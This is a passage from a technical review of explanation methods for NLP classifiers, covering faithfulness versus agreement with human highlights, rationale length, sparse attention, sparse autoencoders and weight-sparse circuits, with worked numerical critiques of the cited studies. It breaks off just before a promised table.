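They base their conclusion that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties on a comparison of models rather than methods. With Gradient×Input, BERT had the higher agreement and the CNN had the better removal score. The conclusion is right for the logical reasons given earlier, but this comparison is poor support for it. BERT scored 0.89 on the intact test texts and the CNN scored 0.77, so the CNN's curve starts lower and would have less area under it even if both explanations were equally good.

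### A study that finds no conflict

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six explanation methods on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, the intent behind short commands to a voice assistant (the SNIPS dataset) and the topic of messages from online discussion groups (20Newsgroups). Instead of human annotators, they used GPT-4, which received each text with its label and ranked the words by their contribution to that label.

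They checked this substitute by comparing GPT-4's rankings with those of one researcher on 74 to 86 texts per model and task. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 for sentiment and 0.86 and 0.83 for intents. GPT-4 evidently ranks words much as this researcher does, but one specialist in language processing may not be typical of readers.

The table gives the removal scores for BERT on 20Newsgroups. Attention rollout is the other remedy that Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside attention flow.

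| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Shapley values and LIME also overlapped highly with GPT-4's top words. Lu and Ma conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can be complementary, and that developers could optimise explanation methods for both.

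The removal tests favour the two winners, Shapley values and LIME, because both methods also work by removing words. In an earlier removal test on BERT, Atanasova and colleagues found that gradients did better than both. It isn't clear why the results differ, though the studies turned gradients into word scores differently and measured different effects of removing words.

The evidence for plausibility is even weaker. Lu and Ma report that the methods' full rankings correlate only weakly with GPT-4's. Some of the ordering is arbitrary. In their example sentence, "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 put "enjoy" first and "the" last, but it hardly matters whether "film" or "buff" ranks higher. The arbitrary order of minor words can't explain most of the disagreement, though, because GPT-4 and the researcher had to order the same minor words and their correlations were above 0.7.

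The more favourable figure is an overlap of over 60% between GPT-4's four most important words and those of Shapley values or LIME, on the sentiment and intent tasks. These texts are very short. If a method picks $k$ of $n$ words at random, its expected overlap with any other set of $k$ words is

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{4}{7.4} \approx 0.54$$

for the sentiment sentences that Lu and Ma used with BERT, which average 7.4 words. The intent texts are about as long. For the sentiment sentences used with RoBERTa, which average 8.9 words, chance gives about 0.45. Correcting an overlap of 60% for chance, in the way that kappa does, leaves 0.13 in the BERT case and 0.27 in the RoBERTa case. The true overlaps are somewhat above 60%, so the corrected figures are somewhat higher, but "over 60%" sounds like far more agreement than it is.

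20Newsgroups is a better test in this respect, because its texts average 24 words for BERT and chance overlap in the top four is only about 17%. Shapley values and LIME had the highest overlap there too. However, Lu and Ma included only texts in which every word was a single token, which left 89 of the 7,019 test texts for BERT. Short messages containing only common words may be unusually easy to explain.

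GPT-4 had no access to BERT's weights, but its ranking had better removal scores than four of the six methods that did use the model. A good topic classifier presumably relies on topical words, such as "voice", "synthesis" and "chips" in a message about electronics, and anyone who knows the topic can guess these. Plausible and faithful explanations then coincide, as they did for the hypothetical classifier that relies on opinion words. This supports the claim that the two properties need not conflict, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer optimised a method for plausibility, because none of the six methods had been optimised for it.

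### Whether models rely on the words that people mark

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran a test similar to Lu and Ma's, but with real human highlights instead of GPT-4's ranking. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, they treated the highlights in six datasets as if an explanation method had produced them, and measured their comprehensiveness and sufficiency for RoBERTa and three simpler models. If human highlights are a gold standard for explanations, they should do well on both measures.

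The highlighted words often don't fully account for a model's prediction. Comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the model usually kept much of its confidence after all the highlighted words were removed. On e-SNLI, keeping only the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.23 on average.

Some individual cases show what goes wrong:

- One text says that *No Way Out* is an album by Puff Daddy and came out on July 1, 1997. The claim to check is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator's highlight left out the album's title, and with only the marked words the model's confidence in its answer almost vanished.
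- An annotator marked one personal attack in a comment that contained two. Comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the other attack was still there.
- In a pair of sentences, a man "sits" on a couch and is "laying" on the couch. The annotator marked those two words as the contradiction, which is a perfectly good reason. With only those words, the probability of the model's label fell by 0.998.

Carton and colleagues attribute the first two failures to the annotator and the third to the model, which had not learned that sitting rules out lying down.

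Probabilities can also be misleading, so they measured how accurately RoBERTa classifies texts that contain only the highlights. They tested both a model trained on full texts and one trained on highlights. The last column of the table gives their overall judgement.

| Dataset | Task | Share of words marked | Accuracy from highlights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | sentiment of long reviews | 11% | strong |
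| MultiRC | questions about a passage | 23% | strong |
| FEVER | checking a claim | 24% | strong |
| e-SNLI | relation between two sentences | 25% | mixed |
| WikiAttack | personal attacks in comments | 19% | poor |
| SST | sentiment of short snippets | 35% | poor |

On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two models did better on the highlights than RoBERTa did on the full text. People can therefore mark words that are good evidence for the correct label even when a normally trained model also relies on other words.

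Sparsity doesn't explain the pattern. The film reviews have the smallest share of marked words and strong results, while SST has the largest share and poor results. The texts differ greatly in length, though, so 11% of a long review is about 82 words and 35% of a snippet is only six or seven. The SST highlights were also inferred from ratings rather than marked by people. People rated the sentiment of every phrase, and Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to select the phrases rated more strongly than any of their parts.

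The structure of the evidence seems to matter more. Deleting random words from the highlights reduced sufficiency slowly in the three single-text tasks (the long reviews, the snippets and the comments), which suggests that the highlighted words repeat one another, as when a review calls a film dreadful in several different ways. Sufficiency fell quickly in the three tasks that compare texts, probably because a claim and its evidence are of little use without each other.

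The results also depend on the model. Human highlights had a larger sufficiency gap for RoBERTa than for the two simplest models in five of the six datasets. This difference does not show that better models agree less with people, because it disappeared when Carton and colleagues divided each score by the drop in confidence for an empty text. The simple models had smaller gaps because their confidence could fall only a little. Even for a single model, the scores kept changing during training after its accuracy had settled.

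In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed the sufficiency gap of human highlights for four models of similar size. The gap was positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, which means that the highlighted words alone left BERT less confident in the correct label and ModernBERT more confident. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) examined highlights in cancer reports and found sufficiency similar to earlier results but lower comprehensiveness, perhaps because such reports mention the same finding several times.

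Kamp and colleagues found that models tended to predict more accurately on texts with the largest sufficiency gaps. They had expected the opposite, since when the gap is small, the highlight seems to contain everything the model needs. They conclude that the gap measures how the remaining words interact with the highlight, rather than how informative the highlight is. Part of the pattern probably comes from how they measured the gap. They used the probability of the correct label, which is below 0.5 when a model gets a two-label text wrong. The gap then can't exceed 0.5, whereas for a correct prediction it can approach 1.

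### How a faithful method loses points

The classifier that uses only the director's name was an extreme case of a faithful explanation scoring badly against a human highlight. A faithful explanation can also lose points when the model does use the highlighted words, as in the sentences about the man on the couch. The model's confidence collapsed without "sits" and "laying", but those two words were not enough by themselves, so it also needed others. Suppose it used four more, such as "man" and "couch" in each sentence. A faithful highlight then has all six words. It includes both of the human-highlighted words, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 1/3 and its token F1 is 0.5. A method that returns only "sits" and "laying" gets a token F1 of 1, even though it omits four of the six words the model used.

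An accurate explanation may therefore score well below 1. If the words a model actually relies on overlap with the human highlight at an F1 of 0.5, a fully accurate explanation scores 0.5, and a method can score higher only by being less accurate. Nobody knows this score for an ordinary model, because calculating it would require the faithful highlight that the methods are trying to estimate.

One could reduce the problem by comparing methods only on texts where removing the human-highlighted words changes the model's output and keeping only those words preserves it. On those texts, there is some reason to think the person and the model used the same words. But the comparison would have the same weaknesses as removal tests, and it would leave out texts where the model's output depends on something strange, which are the ones a developer most needs explained.

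### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

EvalxNLP, a toolkit by Dhaini and colleagues, now makes this kind of comparison routine. It runs eight explanation methods on a text classifier and measures all three properties. It measures plausibility with token F1, IOU F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, and sparsity with entropy and the Gini index. Two of its four faithfulness measures are "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out random parts of each word's vector according to the word's importance instead of deleting whole words. The other two remove words in order of importance and track performance, and one of these is the area measure that Atanasova and colleagues used.

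In a test on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, the most faithful method overall was DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. SHAP was the most plausible, and Integrated Gradients was the sparsest. Dhaini and colleagues advise users to choose a method by the property that matters most to them. That is sensible advice, but having a different best method for each property doesn't establish a trade-off, which would require methods that do better on one measure to tend to do worse on another. With eight methods and three unrelated measures, a different method would most likely come first on each.

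*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports overlap and removal scores on HateXplain, a set of English social-media posts, and BullySent, a set of posts in Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The table gives overlap as token F1 with human highlights, and removal as the drop in the model's confidence when the top words are taken out.

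| Method | HateXplain, F1 | HateXplain, drop | BullySent, F1 | BullySent, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each explanation method, using that method's scores to push the model towards the human highlights, so we can learn little about the methods themselves by comparing their results. On the Hinglish posts, Gradient×Input has the lowest overlap and the largest drop, which looks like a conflict between the two measures. On the English posts, LIME is last on both. Qureshi and colleagues also limited LIME to shorter highlights than the other methods, and removing fewer words tends to cause a smaller drop.

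The most plausible method varies just as much in other studies. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) compared five methods with the annotations of three machine-learning experts on film reviews and tweets, and found that LIME matched the annotations best. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model replaces words with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them, as LIME does. The paper measures plausibility as the probability that a word people marked scores higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance. On film-review sentences, the new method scored 0.681 and Integrated Gradients 0.665. The paper reports a 34% improvement over LIME, which implies that LIME scored barely above chance, at about 0.51.

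*LIME-LLM* presents its higher agreement with people as a sign that fluent replacements reflect the classifier's decisions better than gradients do. The couch example rules out that inference. The higher agreement shows that the method's scores are closer to people's. Only the separate faithfulness tests provide evidence about the classifier, and in those the method did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

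Another 2026 paper, *Learning to Explain*, defends using human highlights as the main standard. It argues that removal tests give the model unfamiliar inputs, miss redundant evidence and have no ground truth to check against, and that agreement with people is a more principled measure where human understanding matters most. The objections to removal tests are fair, but human highlights don't provide a ground truth about the model either.

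## Experiments that vary the length of explanations

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers fixed the length of explanations at the start or let the method determine it. Varying the length shows what is lost when explanations are shorter. Some experiments shorten the text given to a model, while others restrict its attention, its internal features or its weights.

### Models that read only their own highlights

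Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the select-predict design, in which a selector picks some words and a predictor sees nothing else. They trained the two parts together, without any human highlights, to minimise

$$\|\hat y - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y$ is the predictor's output and $y$ is the correct answer. The first term is the task loss. The second increases with the number of words in the highlight, and the third increases with the number of points where the highlight starts or stops, which favours whole phrases.

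Suppose that, for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the predictor outputs 0.75 from "superb" alone and 0.88 from "acting" and "superb", and the correct answer is 1. The squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.0144. If we ignore the third term, adding "acting" lowers the total only when $\lambda_1$ is below 0.048. With the third term, adding "is" as well may lower the total, because "acting is superb" has one boundary inside the sentence, while "acting" and "superb" selected separately have three.

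A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so ordinary training can't adjust the selector directly. Lei and colleagues had the selector output a probability for each word, drew sample highlights from those probabilities, and made samples with a low loss more likely.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" (Lei et al., 2016) tested a model that predicts ratings from a selected subset of a review's words. The data were beer reviews of about 145 words each, in which drinkers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For about 1,000 reviews, annotators had labelled which aspect each sentence described. When the model used 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. When it used 7% of the words, 95% came from the right sentences for smell and 80% for palate. An attention-based model that selected about as many words reached 81%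 for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. This measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence, including "the", counts as correct.

In this design, the unselected words can affect the output only by changing which words the selector picks, so the sufficiency gap is always zero. But the selector reads the whole text, and the selected words don't show why it picked them, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented review about Iran.

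The highlight can also omit good evidence. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a remedy that trains an adversary on the unselected words, so that the selector learns to select every useful word. This conflicts with the length penalty, because if ten words in a review carry equal evidence, the selector would have to include all ten.

### Setting the share of text in advance

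The penalty $\lambda_1$ sets a price per word rather than a length, so researchers have to find by trial and error which price gives the length they want. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set a target share $\pi$ instead. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. In their model, which selects whole sentences, the compressed version is the highlight. They add this penalty to the task loss:

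$$\beta \sum_j \left[\theta_j \log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right]$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the probability that the selector keeps sentence $j$, and $\beta$ is a weight, which they set to 1. With a target of 20%, the penalty is 0 when the selector keeps a sentence with probability 0.2. It rises to 0.22 when the selector is certain to drop the sentence and to 1.61 when it is certain to keep it. Keeping a sentence with certainty therefore gives a lower total loss than dropping it with certainty only if the task loss is lower by more than about 1.39.

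The new method gives better control over length. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, it kept 22% of the sentences on average. A version of the older penalty that applied only above the target kept 4%.

The table shows validation results at different shares. FEVER is the claim-checking dataset, and overlap means IOU F1 against human highlights. The threshold for a match is an IOU of 0.1, which is much more lenient than the 0.5 that DeYoung and colleagues used.

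| Dataset | Share of sentences kept | Task score (F1) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96% | 88.5 | 36.2 |
| FEVER | 20% | 85.6 | 45.5 |
| FEVER | 14% | 85.6 | 45.7 |
| Film reviews | 98% | 91.0 | 24.2 |
| Film reviews | 45% | 87.0 | 25.6 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 86.5 | 22.3 |

On FEVER, shortening the highlights lowered accuracy and made the highlights more plausible. Human highlights in this dataset are short, so a model that marks nearly everything has poor precision. On film reviews, overlap with human highlights hardly changed. The task scores on film reviews are noisy, since a model given the full text scored 88.0, three points below the model that kept 98% of it.

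On the test sets of five datasets, the method scored 0.4 to 7 points below a model that read the full text. The largest loss was on film reviews, where the score fell from 91.0 to 84.0. But a predictor that Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested on human highlights scored 97.0, so a short highlight can contain enough evidence. Shortening the text may reduce accuracy only slightly if the selector finds the right sentences. The 97.0 is probably too high, though, because annotators knew the sentiment they were justifying, and their choice of sentences can reveal the label.

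Overlap with human highlights also has a weakness as a measure of the model's highlights. On film reviews, marking the entire text gives a token F1 of 35.1, compared with 27.5 for the model's selection, even though the entire text is not a better explanation. It scores higher because the human highlights there are long enough for perfect recall to make up for poor precision.

A short highlight can let a reader see at once why a model made a mistake. For example, a critic praised *Babe* but panned its sequel, and the model classified the review of the sequel as positive. The model's highlight contained sentences praising the original film.

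### Whether readers understand the shortest highlights

Lei and colleagues assumed that a short highlight is easy to interpret. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested this assumption on readers. They built LimitedInk, a select-predict model that keeps a fixed share of the words and takes their context into account. (A selector that evaluates each word separately might keep "life-affirming" and drop the "not" before it.) They trained five versions, which kept 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text.

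The user experiment used 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Some participants saw only the highlighted words, with ellipses of random length in place of the rest. They guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Others saw random passages from the same reviews, matched to the highlights in total length and number of separate pieces. No one saw the same review twice, because seeing it at several lengths would have gradually revealed the text. Of 200 workers recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 110 took part, and they completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

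At the 10% level, participants were right 61% of the time with the model's highlights and 63% of the time with random words. At every longer length, they did better with the model's highlights. The table gives F1 scores for participants' guesses on negative and positive reviews.

| Share of words | Negative, highlights | Negative, random | Positive, highlights | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
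| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest highlights are not the best for readers, whose accuracy starts to level off when the highlights cover around 40% of the text. Most earlier studies of these reviews had highlighted 10% to 30%.

The result at 10% shows that the highlights were no better than random words, but not that they were worse. Each condition had roughly 585 answers, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels participants chose, not how often they were right.

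Length also seems unlikely to have been the problem. Even the shortest highlights averaged around 77 words, and a classifier in Carton and colleagues' study did well on human highlights of about that length. A tenth of a review can evidently contain enough evidence, but the 10% version of LimitedInk seems to have selected the wrong words. To separate the effect of length from that of word choice, the experiment would have needed a group that saw human highlights of the same length.

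The 10% highlights were enough for the model to make its prediction but were no more informative to readers than random words. The same was true of many of the reduced inputs in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) treat the cost of brevity formally, for classifiers in general. They want explanations to respect the limits of human memory, which holds about seven separate items and copes with only four or five that interact. For an explanation that lists some features of an input, they define the error as the probability that another input with the same features gets a different label. The task is to find the explanation of at most $k$ features with the smallest error:

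$$\min_{|S| \le k} \Pr\big[f(z) \ne f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $S$ is the set of listed features and $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on them. In the paper's example, it takes six facts about a loan applicant to guarantee approval. Of the applicants who share just two of these facts, a high income and a low debt ratio, 98% are approved, so an explanation that leaves out the other four is wrong for 2% of them.

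If a short explanation came with an error rate, readers would know how far to trust it, which they can't tell from a highlight alone. But the rate depends on how one draws the random inputs, and for text these would often be as unnatural as the inputs in removal tests. Koriche and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks, finding the best explanation is computationally intractable even when the explanation gives each feature a weight, so in practice researchers have to settle for approximations.

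### Sparse attention

Another way to get a shorter explanation is to make the model's attention sparse. Softmax, the usual function for turning raw scores into attention weights, gives every position some weight, whereas sparsemax can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. For raw scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If attention weights showed which words mattered, the words with nonzero sparsemax weights would form a short but complete explanation.

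Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, point out that attention usually applies to vectors in which earlier layers have mixed information from several words. Even if the position of "superb" received all the attention, the output could still depend on the whole sentence.

They measured this mixing in LSTMs and small transformers trained on film reviews (IMDb and SST) and newsgroup posts (20News). For each internal vector, they computed how much each input word affected it, then divided the entropy of these effects by its maximum possible value. A result of 0 means the vector depends on only one word, and 1 means it depends equally on all of them. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so the vectors generally depended on many words, with both sparse attention and softmax.

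Next, they compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance scores for the words and for the internal vectors. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
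| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention was usually a better guide to which vectors mattered, but it was a worse guide to which words mattered in four of the six cases and clearly better in only one. A user who uses the attention weights to highlight important words would therefore tend to get a shorter explanation that is no more faithful.

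A retraining experiment suggests why attention weights provide so little information about words. Meister and colleagues moved an LSTM's attention on IMDb away from its normal pattern. With the rest of the model fixed, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they retrained the whole model with the unusual pattern, accuracy stayed at 0.90, presumably because the model learned to store the same information at other positions.

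One of Meister and colleagues' stronger claims, that importance spreads over more input words as attention becomes sparser, is doubtful. The correlations they report between the sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since higher settings mean sparser attention, importance became more concentrated, unless there is a sign error. Whichever reading is right, the correlations in the table show that sparse attention does not reliably highlight the words a model relies on. But those correlations depend on gradients, which are also an imperfect record of what a model relies on. Meister and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help explain models' decisions.

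Sparsity is more promising when it limits how attention mixes information between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers trained to add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary model spreads its attention widely. The sparse model first attends to the two digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carried digit if there is one. Readers can follow the steps of the addition in the sparse model's attention pattern.

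Researchers can check the pattern against a known procedure for addition, which is a toy problem, but no such procedure exists for film reviews. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have also made the attention of an already trained language model sparse, but this requires fine-tuning. The resulting explanation describes the fine-tuned model, which may work differently from the original.

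### Sparse features inside a model

Because each internal vector mixes information from many words, some researchers try to explain the vectors directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people recognise. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version. It starts with a vector $x$ from one layer of the language model and computes a value for each feature, replacing negative values with zero:

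$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

It then adds up the features' directions, weighted by these values, to reconstruct the vector:

$$\hat x = W_D h + b_D$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

For example, a dictionary might have three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two features, with values 4 and 3, reproduce the vector (4, 3) exactly at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third feature, with value 5, reproduces the vector alone at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours it.

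The usual measure of sparsity is the number of active features, meaning those with non-zero values. To test the reconstruction, researchers put $\hat x$ in place of $x$, run the rest of the language model and record how well it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the vector. The loss recovered resembles the sufficiency test for highlights. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0, the loss recovered is 0.95. This score is close to 1 because replacing the vector with zeros raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.35, which, in natural-log units, lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%.

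More active features generally allow a better reconstruction but give a person more to read. Developers of new autoencoders have mostly tried to improve this trade-off, assuming that this makes features easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues tested that assumption on more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, with between 20 and 1,000 active features. Their eight measures include how well single features match known concepts, whether separate concepts have separate features, and how well a language model can describe a feature. For the last measure, a language model describes the feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

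Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were slightly worse at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, and were much better at separating concepts.

The sparsity penalty can damage features in a way that reconstruction scores don't reveal. A text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by including the mammal information in "pig" and turning "mammal" into "mammals except pigs". The reconstruction is just as good and the explanation is shorter, but the name "mammal" is now misleading. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%.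 The description "starts with S" would be plausible and would probably do well in the prediction test, because few test examples would include the words on which the feature fails.

An autoencoder with unlimited features could have one for every possible vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, but the features would explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing autoencoders at several sparsity levels and on several measures. They also note that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

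### Models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, whereas an autoencoder tries to find simple parts in a model that is already trained. For several simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could without losing performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, serves as an explanation of how the model does the task. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with similar pretraining loss.

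The circuits passed the same two tests used for highlights: the circuit alone could do the task, and removing it from the full model severely impaired performance. Including more connections could make a circuit as accurate as desired, so there is a direct trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness. Sparse weights improve this trade-off because a much smaller circuit achieves the same accuracy.

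*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the main limitations, so the method doesn't yet explain the large dense models that people use. The OpenAI researchers propose a partial solution called bridges, which are linear maps that convert between the internal vectors of a dense model and those of a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. A circuit in the sparse model might then be evidence of how the dense model works, but the dense model could still compute the same vectors in a different way.

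### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Measurements on a sample of text don't guarantee that a reconstruction will work on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that holds with high probability. They run a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction at one layer and call the result a proxy. They then bound the original model's loss on new text by way of the proxy:

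$$R_{\text{model}} \le R_{\text{proxy}} + \epsilon + \Delta\eta + \text{sampling error}$$

$R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's loss, and $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. The proxy may use only features that were active in an earlier sample of text. $\eta$ is the share of new inputs that need other features, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The certificate succeeds if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

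It succeeded for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, the result depended heavily on the layer. The model's own loss is 5.29 bits per token, and the loss from guessing is 16.97 bits. The last column of the table gives the bound with unlimited data, which eliminates the sampling error.

| Layer | Change in loss, ε (bits) | Proxy's top token matches the model's | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
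|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Reconstructions at later layers were more accurate, and the remaining layers amplified their errors less. GPT-2 Small showed little difference between layers, so this isn't a general rule. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also randomly reassigned the feature values to other features. This kept the number of active features and their values the same, but the change in loss grew substantially in all three models. Like the entropy of importance scores in the gaze comparison, sparsity alone doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful.

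Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. At layer 20, the bound is well below the guessing loss, yet the proxy's most likely next token differs from the model's 64% of the time. The test is lenient because the proxy's loss is roughly the model's loss plus $\epsilon$, so the bound is roughly the model's loss plus $2\epsilon$. For Llama, with enough data and few missing features, any $\epsilon$ below about 5.8 bits passes. A reconstruction that divided the typical probability of the correct token by 32, a change of 5 bits, could still pass. The measured change in loss and the rate of matching tokens are more informative than whether the autoencoder passes. Neither shows whether a person can interpret the features, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave out of their definition of faithfulness.

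## Experiments that train models on human data

A length penalty during training shortens a model's explanations, but it doesn't favour the words that people would choose. Researchers can add that preference by training on human highlights or gaze data. They hope that a classifier that relies on the director's name will learn to use the opinion words instead, so that its explanations become more plausible and stay faithful. But the training may change only the explanation, while the classifier still relies on the name.

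### A penalty for departing from human data

The usual objective adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the label, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the model's importance scores are from the human data, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training recomputes the scores at every step, so they have to be quick to compute. Many researchers use the attention weights of the last layer.

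*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents human annotations of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label, an average of about five words per post.

To turn these highlights into a target for attention, Mathew and colleagues write each one as a list of ones and zeros, average the lists, and apply a softmax so that the weights add up to 1:

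$$t_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of annotators who marked word $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the target concentrates on marked words. Suppose one person marks "acting" and "superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and another marks only "superb". At a temperature of 1, "superb" gets a weight of 0.24, "acting" gets 0.15 and each of the other seven words gets 0.09. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.014.

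The penalty is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's attention weights $a_i$, as *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes it:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = -\sum_i t_i \ln a_i$$

Suppose the model's attention is 0.50 on "superb", 0.20 on "but", 0.10 on "acting" and 0.20 spread evenly over the other six words. With the sharper target, the penalty is 1.11. Moving 0.17 from "but" to "superb" lowers it to 0.91. If $\lambda$ is 1, this change lowers the total loss if it raises the task loss by less than 0.20. The penalty therefore discourages attention to "but" even if the word is useful for the task.

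The target also determines how sparse the attention should be. In the example, the target's entropy is 3.06 bits at a temperature of 1, close to the maximum of 3.17, and 1.23 bits at a temperature of 0.25. Normal posts have no highlights, so Mathew and colleagues give every word in them equal weight. Training then favours attention concentrated on a few words in hateful posts and equal attention to every word in normal ones, whatever the model relies on.

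### Whether the model changes or only its explanation

Training with such a penalty can have three results, which the table separates by what researchers would measure before and after.

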